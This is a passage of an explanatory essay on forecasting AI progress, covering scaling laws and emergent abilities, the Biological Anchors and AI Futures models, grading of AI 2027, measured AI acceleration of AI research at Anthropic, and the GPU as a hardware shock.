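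Evidence is mixed on how tightly loss is linked to ability. One study cited by *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* found that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Another, which Lourie and colleagues rely on, found that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even across different designs, if they were trained on the same data. These findings are compatible if the difference comes from the data. Two models can predict text equally well on average even though one was trained on much more mathematics. This makes forecasting harder, because developers change their training data from one model to the next and rarely publish what the data contain.

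Forecast accuracy also depends on how hard the problem is. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a mean error of 3.56% over 66 tasks for standard S-shaped scaling laws, and 1.99% for a neural network trained to make the predictions. But the network's inputs included the accuracy a model had reached earlier. It is much harder to predict a large model's score on a test that all the small models fail.

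van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, took on this harder problem. They used the Delphi models and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The largest model, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, solves 25.9% of the problems. A standard scaling law, fitted to models with at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, came out 13 percentage points too low. Adding models of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP hardly helped, and the forecast was still 12 points too low. The small models score near zero, so there is no trend to extend.

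The researchers therefore gave the small models hints. They showed a model part of a worked solution, showed it the solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. With enough help, even weak models solve some problems, so the researchers could fit a single curve to accuracy as a function of model size and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero then gives a forecast for the real test. With hints from a stronger model, the same small models gave a forecast within 3 points of the true score. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

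This is the strongest result so far on the link to tasks, and it extrapolates over a factor of a thousand in compute. Two limits matter for long forecasts. The models in each family differ only in scale, so the curve cannot account for a change in training methods. The method also requires a worked solution or a model that is already better at the task, and there may be neither for an ability that no system has yet.

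### Whether abilities appear suddenly

On GSM8K, the Delphi models score close to zero up to about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and then reach 25.9% with ten times as much compute. Researchers call such jumps emergent abilities.

One side in the dispute over sudden jumps in benchmark scores blames the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves 3%, and at 90% it solves 35%. The model's skill at each step improves steadily, but its benchmark score stays near zero and then jumps. The Delphi results fit this account because below about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities that the models assign to correct answers improve smoothly. The smooth curves that van Adrichem and colleagues got with hints also support it.

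The other side replies that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. Lourie and colleagues cite studies in which the irregularity persisted with carefully chosen measures, and others in which performance got worse with scale or fell before it rose. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* likewise describes tasks on which performance plateaus or declines as models grow. Unforgiving scoring does not explain why a larger model would do worse.

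The first side is probably right about many benchmarks, but that helps forecasters less than it seems to, because a smooth curve is useful only to someone who knew beforehand what to measure. OpenAI has had better data than almost anyone and was still surprised. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's loss on its own test text as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. (These figures come from different text than Chinchilla's, so they can't be compared with 1.94.) Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. After OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, its systems began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he says that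 OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

### What changed in 2024

Hoffmann's formula covers only pre-training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering. The formula includes neither the compute used for reinforcement learning nor the compute used for answering.

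In his reply to OpenAI about perplexity, Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but says later training can add a great deal. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the new kind of training, has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

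A forecaster with a perfect scaling law in early 2024 would therefore have predicted the next models' loss correctly but badly underestimated what they could do. Models that don't reason in this way have gained 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index since o1, against 14 for the best models overall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on the index to April 2024 and a smaller one in METR's time horizons to October. The first date is five months before o1 came out, so reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration, or the method may not date the change that precisely.

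Pre-training still matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the gains in that period came from later stages of training. But the loss then fell steeply in 2026, and the mathematical results followed. Pre-training and reinforcement learning also depend on each other. In reinforcement learning a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, and *The sample efficiency black hole* notes that this requires some chance of success to begin with. Better pre-training can raise that chance above zero. If so, the gains from the two stages don't simply add up, and a separate scaling law for each wouldn't be enough to predict their combined effect.

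When OpenAI announced o1, it published scaling results for the new stages. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for time spent on answers. Some gains from extra compute at the time of use follow from simple probability. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are much more useful for a computer program, which a test can check, than for a business plan. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds a similar divide, with the scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute mostly stable over time except in mathematical reasoning, where they keep rising.

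These results are much less general than the law for pre-training. A curve for one model on one competition gives no exponent that forecasters can apply elsewhere. Van Adrichem and colleagues successfully predicted scores for post-trained models, but they did so from the number of parameters, not the amount of reinforcement learning. They mention predictable scaling of reinforcement learning as a future application.

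### When training text runs short

The formula also assumes that developers can always find more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers increase model size and training text in proportion, the text they need grows 2.2-fold a year, or 56-fold in five years. *The sample efficiency black hole* puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, compared with about 200 million for a person from birth to adulthood. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that in 2028 a leading model will have a quarter of the text it needs, and in 2031 a fifteenth.

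Developers can show a model the same text several times, but all of Hoffmann's runs used less than one pass through the data. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, describe what goes wrong with the formula in this case. It treats a repeated token as if it were new. It has no way to represent overfitting, in which a large model memorizes a small body of text and gets worse at predicting anything else. And as the text shrinks toward nothing, the predicted loss goes to infinity, although a model that has learned nothing can simply guess. Their replacement is

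*L* = *E* + (*L*<sub>0</sub> − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* = *a*/*N<sup>α</sup>* + *b*/*T<sup>β</sup>* + *cN<sup>γ</sup>*/*D<sup>δ</sup>*

Here *T* is the total number of tokens the model reads, *D* is the number of unique tokens, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss of an untrained model. The formula behaves much like Hoffmann's when *h* is small, and the loss levels off at *L*<sub>0</sub> when *h* is very large. The part with *c* represents overfitting, since it grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique text. But forecasters have to estimate more constants to use this formula, and they already struggle to estimate the original five.

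Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of text relatively smoothly by training on data that AI systems generate themselves, for example by acting in simulations. According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, reinforcement learning already does this but needs huge numbers of examples from human experts in each field. Either way, developers would no longer be training on the kind of general text for which researchers estimated the constants.

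### Scaling laws on the four tests

Scaling laws predict loss, which is a stable measure within one project. Companies can use loss to compare their models only if they agree on which texts to measure it on.

Scaling laws are also fairly useful for identifying causes, since the formula separates the effects of model size and the amount of training text. However, better algorithms and better data appear only as changes in the formula's constants, which it doesn't explain.

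The best argument for scaling laws is that they have predicted new results. The regularity has held over many orders of magnitude, Chinchilla confirmed a surprising recommendation, and the Delphi team published its forecast in advance and missed by 0.2%. Few formulas in economics or technology forecasting can match that record. Genewein and colleagues cite cases in which simple scaling laws break down, and the laws have predicted loss much better than task performance. These limits don't justify dismissing the laws as mere curve-fitting.

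The last test is whether scaling laws still hold when the inputs change, and they pass it only for some kinds of change. If growth in compute halves, the formula still works. Starting from Chinchilla and using the published constants, three years of fivefold annual growth would lower the predicted loss to 1.81, and three years of 2.5-fold annual growth would lower it to 1.85. A trend line drawn against dates cannot account for such a slowdown. But the formula did not predict that developers would change how they train models in 2024, and it could not be used to calculate the effect.

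## Models that combine compute, algorithms and research effort

Scaling laws don't include dates, so a forecaster who wants to predict a year must also estimate how fast compute will grow, how fast algorithms will improve, and how much of both a future AI would need. Several forecasting models do this by combining the two into effective compute. They estimate how fast it grows, set a required level, and calculate when it will reach that level. Because the models estimate each cause separately, other people can later check which estimates were wrong.

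### The Biological Anchors model

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in 2020. It forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The model has four inputs:

- **Spending:** how fast the budgets for the largest training runs grow.
- **Price:** how fast the number of operations that a dollar buys grows.
- **Algorithmic progress:** how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result.
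- **Required compute:** how much calculation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.

Multiplying the first three growth rates gives the growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the required level is *R* times today's, the wait is

years = log *R* / log *g*

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. In his February 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander puts the required level about twelve orders of magnitude higher.

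Nobody knew the required level, so Cotra estimated it in several ways, mostly from biology, and took a weighted average. Some of these "anchors" start from the computing power of the human brain and assume the AI must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another is the total computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution, nearly all of it by nematode worms. The median forecast was around 2050.

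Cotra treated algorithmic progress as a steady rate. In 2023 Tom Davidson made it depend on research effort and let AI supply some of that effort. His model divides work into many tasks, and AI can do a larger share of them as effective compute grows. AI then adds to the labor of human researchers, the extra research improves algorithms and chips, and effective compute grows faster. Davidson uses a value of 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, so tripling efficiency in a year requires about 2.4 times the effort.

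This feedback moved the median about ten years earlier, to the early 2040s, and made the final stage of automation short. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the forecast, Davidson expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems following within another year.

### Five years of data

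In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in these models with Epoch AI's figures, which drew on data from 2020 to 2025 that Cotra and Davidson did not have. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

The number 3.6 also turns up in the observed data, where it is the growth of physical compute alone. Hardware by itself therefore delivered all the growth that the two forecasters had expected from hardware and algorithms together. Dividing their 3.6 by the 1.3 they assumed for algorithms leaves about 2.8 for hardware, which makes it possible to correct one input at a time:

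| Growth per year | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| With algorithmic progress corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| As observed | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the correction moves the date from the early 2040s to the early 2030s. The full models are more complicated than this division and gave somewhat later dates. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson had expected 30% a year, and Epoch AI found 200%. They came close on spending and price, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centers, but they didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Epoch AI's newer estimate of fivefold growth in training compute would shorten the wait further, to about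 ten years.

This is close to an out-of-sample test, because the forecasts were recorded before the data came in. But it tests only how fast effective compute grows. Nobody can check how much effective compute such an AI requires until one exists, and an error of one order of magnitude in that estimate moves the date by about a year at the observed growth rate.

Alexander notes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and he counts the match with current opinion in the model's favor. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on two changes Crox made. Faster growth moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the required compute from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Crox based that cut on a rough estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate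 about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet. The compute required had halved roughly every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

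Cotra then lengthened the halving time, reasoning that researchers could tune their methods directly for a narrow test such as image recognition, but not for a transformative AI that nobody had built. Her rate of 30% a year means a halving every 32 months. With the paper's figure, the wait in the table would have been 18 years instead of 21.6. Epoch AI's rate would have cut almost five more years, so her adjustment accounts for less of the error than the paper's figure does.

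According to Alexander, later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains. Much more remained to be improved at the frontier.

Even with the right task, researchers have to infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Suppose models improve over two years by as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would have achieved, while physical compute is estimated to have grown tenfold. Researchers attribute the remaining factor of ten to algorithmic progress, at a rate of about 3.2-fold a year. If the estimate was too high by a factor of two and compute actually grew only fivefold, the remaining factor is 20 and the rate is about 4.5-fold a year. Outsiders have no compute estimate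 for most recent closed models.

The remainder also includes other improvements, such as cleaner training text, so Epoch AI attributes its estimate of a threefold annual saving to both new training techniques and better data. The study behind that figure had few data points, combined different tests, and could not separate the effects of algorithms from those of data. Ho and colleagues give a range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving a year, so the rate remains very uncertain from the historical record.

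The saving from an invention can also depend on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beats older designs in large models but does worse in very small ones, so a researcher who tested it only in very small models would have recorded a loss. Measured savings can also overstate lasting progress, because some adjustments that help one family of models don't carry over to the next.

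Scale dependence is also a problem for these models, because they multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent. If some inventions help only in larger models, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured progress in algorithms, and the forecast dates would be too early. The approach has become harder to justify since 2024, because developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning and for longer answers. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines capability.

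### One bad input, or a model that nobody should have trusted

Alexander, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, defends most of Biological Anchors. He argues that AI improved mainly through more compute, that the improvement was fairly smooth, and that with one corrected input the model would have given a valuable forecast six years ahead. He thinks the odd anchors had little effect because the highest and lowest canceled out. Removing all of them except the one based on a human brain that plans over hours or days would barely change the result.

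He is more critical of how the model handled uncertainty, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had pointed out the reason a couple of years after the report appeared. Cotra used single values for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, instead of ranges that changed over time. With a range of 1.3 to 3 for that input alone, the simple calculation gives 13 to 22 years.

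The blogger nostalgebraist had objected that an elaborate model can depend mainly on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the others. He thought the decisive assumption was that Moore's law would continue, but that assumption has mattered little so far. He was right, however, to worry about algorithmic progress. He quoted Cotra's remark about how little she had researched it and told readers to discount the forecast for that reason.

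Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He did not believe that anyone could use facts about brains or evolution to estimate how much compute an AI would need. He also expected some new approach to make the calculation obsolete, a change that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. Alexander accepts the conclusion about dates but has not yet seen such a new approach. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 a change in the trend that is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

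Critics of Alexander's defense think reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, since they let developers gain capability without the usual increase in training compute. They also object to the averaging. Multiplying rough guesses can work well when the errors are moderate and independent. If five factors are each typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This fails if one factor has no connection to reality, which may be true of a count of nematode neurons firing over hundreds of millions of years. Averaging an absurdly high guess with an absurdly low one can produce a sensible number, but that number is no better supported than the guesses.

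The record supports Alexander on the growth of compute and the critics on how much is required. Cotra's method of multiplying growth rates worked, and it let others find the mistake. The bad input was the one researchers could measure least well, so the error wasn't simply bad luck. Its true value is still disputed. The anchors remain untested, so even a model with perfect growth rates could be wrong by many years.

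### Replacing the brain with a benchmark

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027* (2025), later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. The scenario is easy to mistake for a forecast that everything in it would happen by the end of 2027.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published the *AI Futures Model*, which keeps effective compute but drops the comparison with the brain. It sets the required level of effective compute by extrapolating METR's time horizons to an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Forecasters still have to guess what time horizon such an AI would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether the AI would need a 100-year horizon.

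In the model, growth in chips, money and staff may slow down, which would delay the milestone, while AI that helps with research would bring it closer. Time horizons may also grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If horizons double every four months, exponential growth gives 2030.

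After coding, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiments need compute, so faster coding helps less and less as programmers wait for results. This is partly why the new model gave later dates than its predecessor. With typical settings from Eli Lifland, another member of the project, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug exaggerated AI's early contribution. Counting compute for experiments, assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and updating other settings each added about a year.

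The forecasters wrote that these repairs changed their views more than the new evidence had. That is a good reason to publish such models, since other people can then find the bugs. It also means that fixing a model can move its forecast by years even when nothing has happened in AI.

### How the dates moved in 2026

By spring, new evidence had begun to move the forecasts earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised task suite and newly measured models both suggested that time horizons were doubling faster. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast about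 six months earlier.

The August update added two other ways to set the required level, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, which is 1 above the speed of working without AI. He expected this excess to double every five months and set the threshold for the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

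The weakest input to this calculation is the estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo gave 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months. Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which would give 13 months.

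All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the settings for each method, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen settings that gave the dates they already believed, although most of them tried not to look at the results before choosing.

### Grading *AI 2027*

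The same group also compares events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had raised the pace estimate to about 75% by July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

How they combine the predictions matters as much as the new data. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The scenario did well on the automation of coding in early 2026 but badly on China, where it had the government merging the country's AI projects by mid-year. Its largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI.

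A pace of 65% is a respectable result for a scenario that many readers found absurd, and the exercise uses predictions published in advance. But the forecasters graded themselves, and the early predictions are mostly about coding tools, revenue and benchmarks. Those results provide little evidence about the later part of the scenario, in which AI takes over research and improves itself within months. Even the capability forecasts are disputed. Naam argues that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success inside the company grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied.

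### AI that does AI research

Davidson's feedback loop was a hypothesis in 2023. By 2026 it had been measured, though not very well. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models. Having Claude lead more tasks also doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process, because the remaining tasks can hold it up.

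METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall range for this speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, and its rough guess that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. If that share is applied to the 1.9-times speedup estimated from Anthropic's benchmark index, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

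METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup with the newest internal model at about 12 times, but METR considered these quick answers very weak evidence. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

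Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by arguing that explaining the speedup would help other companies achieve it. In his response, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much.

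Cotra (2026), who also wrote Biological Anchors, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster algorithms would have to improve to double the pace of overall AI progress. Researchers improve only the algorithms, while training compute grows at its own pace, so if compute doesn't speed up, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. With Epoch AI's figures from the table, effective compute would have to grow by about 10.7 × 10.7, or 114-fold a year. Compute would supply a factor of 3.6, so algorithmic progress would have to rise from threefold to about 32-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is about three times as fast, near the top of Cotra's range of two to three.

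Research depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' work. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast with the same compute then takes four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. If work mattered more than experiments, with a weight of 0.7, the initial range of four to nine would fall to about 2.7 to 4.8. Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate fits the staff's answer of 12, but METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence.

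Forecasters disagree most about whether each doubling of AI research speed will take less time than the one before. Suppose AI has taken over the research completely and compute stays fixed. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take less than 17 months, and the total never reaches 20 months however many follow. If each takes 1.2 times as long, five doublings take almost four years. The AI 2027 model used a ratio of about 0.7. The December 2025 model had a median ratio of 1.2, but the ratio was below 1 in 38% of its simulations. Much of the difference came from a new estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, which few people have tried to measure.

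METR's findings surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An error like this within a single year is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that depend on the same quantity over ten years.

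The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group had recently judged most other measures to be behind it. All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", one that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Lifland had brought his median for this milestone forward three years, from about 2030, mainly because of one report whose most important evidence is not public.

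## What counts as an exogenous hardware shock, tested on the GPU

Most forecasting models of AI take the growth of compute as given, so they are vulnerable to exogenous shocks, which are abrupt changes whose causes lie outside the model. The GPU is a natural example. Game players paid for its development, and AI researchers adopted it around 2010, when training compute began to grow much faster.

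Whether an event is exogenous depends on the model. An earthquake that closes a chip factory is a shock to a model that only extends a curve of training compute. An insurer's model might already include a yearly probability of such an earthquake, so only the timing would be a surprise. It also matters when the model was made. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the change around 2010 came before Cotra's 2020 forecast, which therefore already included the faster growth. A forecaster working in 2009 would not have had data on that growth.

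Not every forecasting error is a shock. Some economists use the word for any movement their equations fail to predict, but that definition is too broad here. Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because she set algorithmic progress too low, not because it changed abruptly. People may also anticipate an event, which Ramey calls the problem of foresight in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*. If chip buyers learn of a tariff a year ahead, they stock up, and part of the effect comes before the tariff takes effect.

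### Three questions

Three questions help to separate a hardware shock from events that resemble one:

1. Did the cause arise outside AI?
2. Was the change abrupt, in the sense that it happened faster than forecasters could notice it and revise their models?
3. Could the model have contained the cause, given what people knew at the time?

An event is an exogenous shock in the full sense if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answer to the third is no. If the model could have included the cause, forecasters can add the missing variable. Otherwise they can only widen their margins of error.

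A chip shortage fails the first question if AI companies cause it by ordering more than factories can make. Economists make the same distinction for oil. Kilian (2009), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike*, separated disruptions to oil supply from rising demand for all industrial commodities and from demand specific to oil. He found that they affect the economy differently, and that strong global demand had driven the price surge of the 2000s, which helps explain why it had not yet caused a major recession. Ryan and Michieka (2024), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike. A Replication of Kilian*, repeated the analysis with newer data and supported his conclusions. A high chip price alone is poor evidence of a shock, because a factory closure reduces the number of chips AI developers get, while a shortage caused by demand can occur when they are getting more than ever.

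A gradual change of trend is not abrupt enough to count as a hardware shock, since a forecaster who updates every year will catch most of it. An algorithmic breakthrough doesn't count either, because it comes from inside AI and changes what developers can do with their compute rather than how much they have. Capabilities may also jump, with no change in chip production, when a new method suddenly lets AI researchers use many suitable chips that already exist. This case is easy to mistake for a hardware shock, but the abrupt event is the new method, and a forecaster could have counted the unused chips beforehand.

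### From game cards to AlexNet

Ordinary computers run on CPUs, general-purpose processors that handle instructions largely one after another and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory. This design suits most software but not neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), researchers knew by the early 1980s that neural networks would need parallel hardware. Several groups built specialized machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they couldn't sell enough to survive. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

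Video games supplied the missing market for GPUs, powerful parallel processors that players were buying in large numbers by the 2000s. In 2005 one group of AI researchers explained how to use GPUs for machine learning, and in 2006 another used them to train a convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies the same small filters across a whole image. At first, programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that let them use the chips for general calculation.

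In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network that learns from unlabeled data, on a GeForce GTX 280 gaming card with 240 cores. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, with the largest gains for large networks. Processing a million examples with a network of 45 million parameters took 29 minutes on the card and more than a day on the CPU. The published networks that the paper listed for comparison had only 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters.

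Raina and colleagues had to adapt their algorithms to the card to get these gains. When they multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers on it, the job took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that was arithmetic and the rest was moving data to and from the card. They therefore kept the network's parameters on the card permanently and sent the training examples in large batches. For sparse coding, another learning method, they redesigned the algorithm and made it 5 to 15 times as fast as earlier methods.

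A 2012 contest to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet produced the result that convinced most of the field. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional network trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. It mislabeled 16.4% of the images, while every other entry since the contest began in 2010 had mislabeled at least 25%. The encyclopedia article *AlexNet* gives the card's launch price as $500, or about $1,000 for two, and its speed as 1.58 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, two cards would perform about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations in five and a half days.

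### The break in compute growth

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable AI systems released since 1952. They found that training compute began growing faster around 2010, and that a separate group of much larger models appeared in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo.

| Systems | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
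|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5-fold |
| Regular scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3-fold |
| Large scale, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3-fold |

A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2010 would have expected compute to grow about 50-fold in ten years. At the new rate, it grew about two-million-fold, roughly 40,000 times the forecast.

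It is less clear how much of the faster growth came from GPUs. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on compute forecasting, explains that Moore's law describes progress within one type of hardware and misses a switch to another. The essay calls the switch from CPUs to GPUs a predominant factor in the growth of computing power, but also says it is unclear how much of the compute trend came from better hardware and how much from higher spending. A one-time 72-fold gain, the largest that Raina and colleagues measured, equals about 11 years of growth at the old rate. If nothing else had changed, compute would have jumped once and then returned to that rate. Instead, growth stayed fast for at least 12 years. On a logarithmic scale, a 72-fold gain covers only about a third of the extra growth up to 2022. Improvements in later GPUs account for some of the rest, but developers must also have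 used more chips and run them for longer.

The break was also hard to see at the time. Sevilla and colleagues found no jump at the transition, and their results barely change if they start the new era in 2012. Their older trend rests on only 19 systems. Even for the years after the break, earlier analysts with smaller samples got very different doubling times. One estimated that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and another that it took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses treated regular and very large models as a single trend.

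### The hardware lottery

Hooker's "hardware lottery" is the claim that research ideas succeed partly because they run well on the machines and software that researchers happen to have. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers invented backpropagation, which calculates how to correct each weight, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks. Most components of AlexNet were therefore decades old, and Hooker attributes much of the delay to unsuitable hardware. Software was also an obstacle, because the main AI languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, were good for logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

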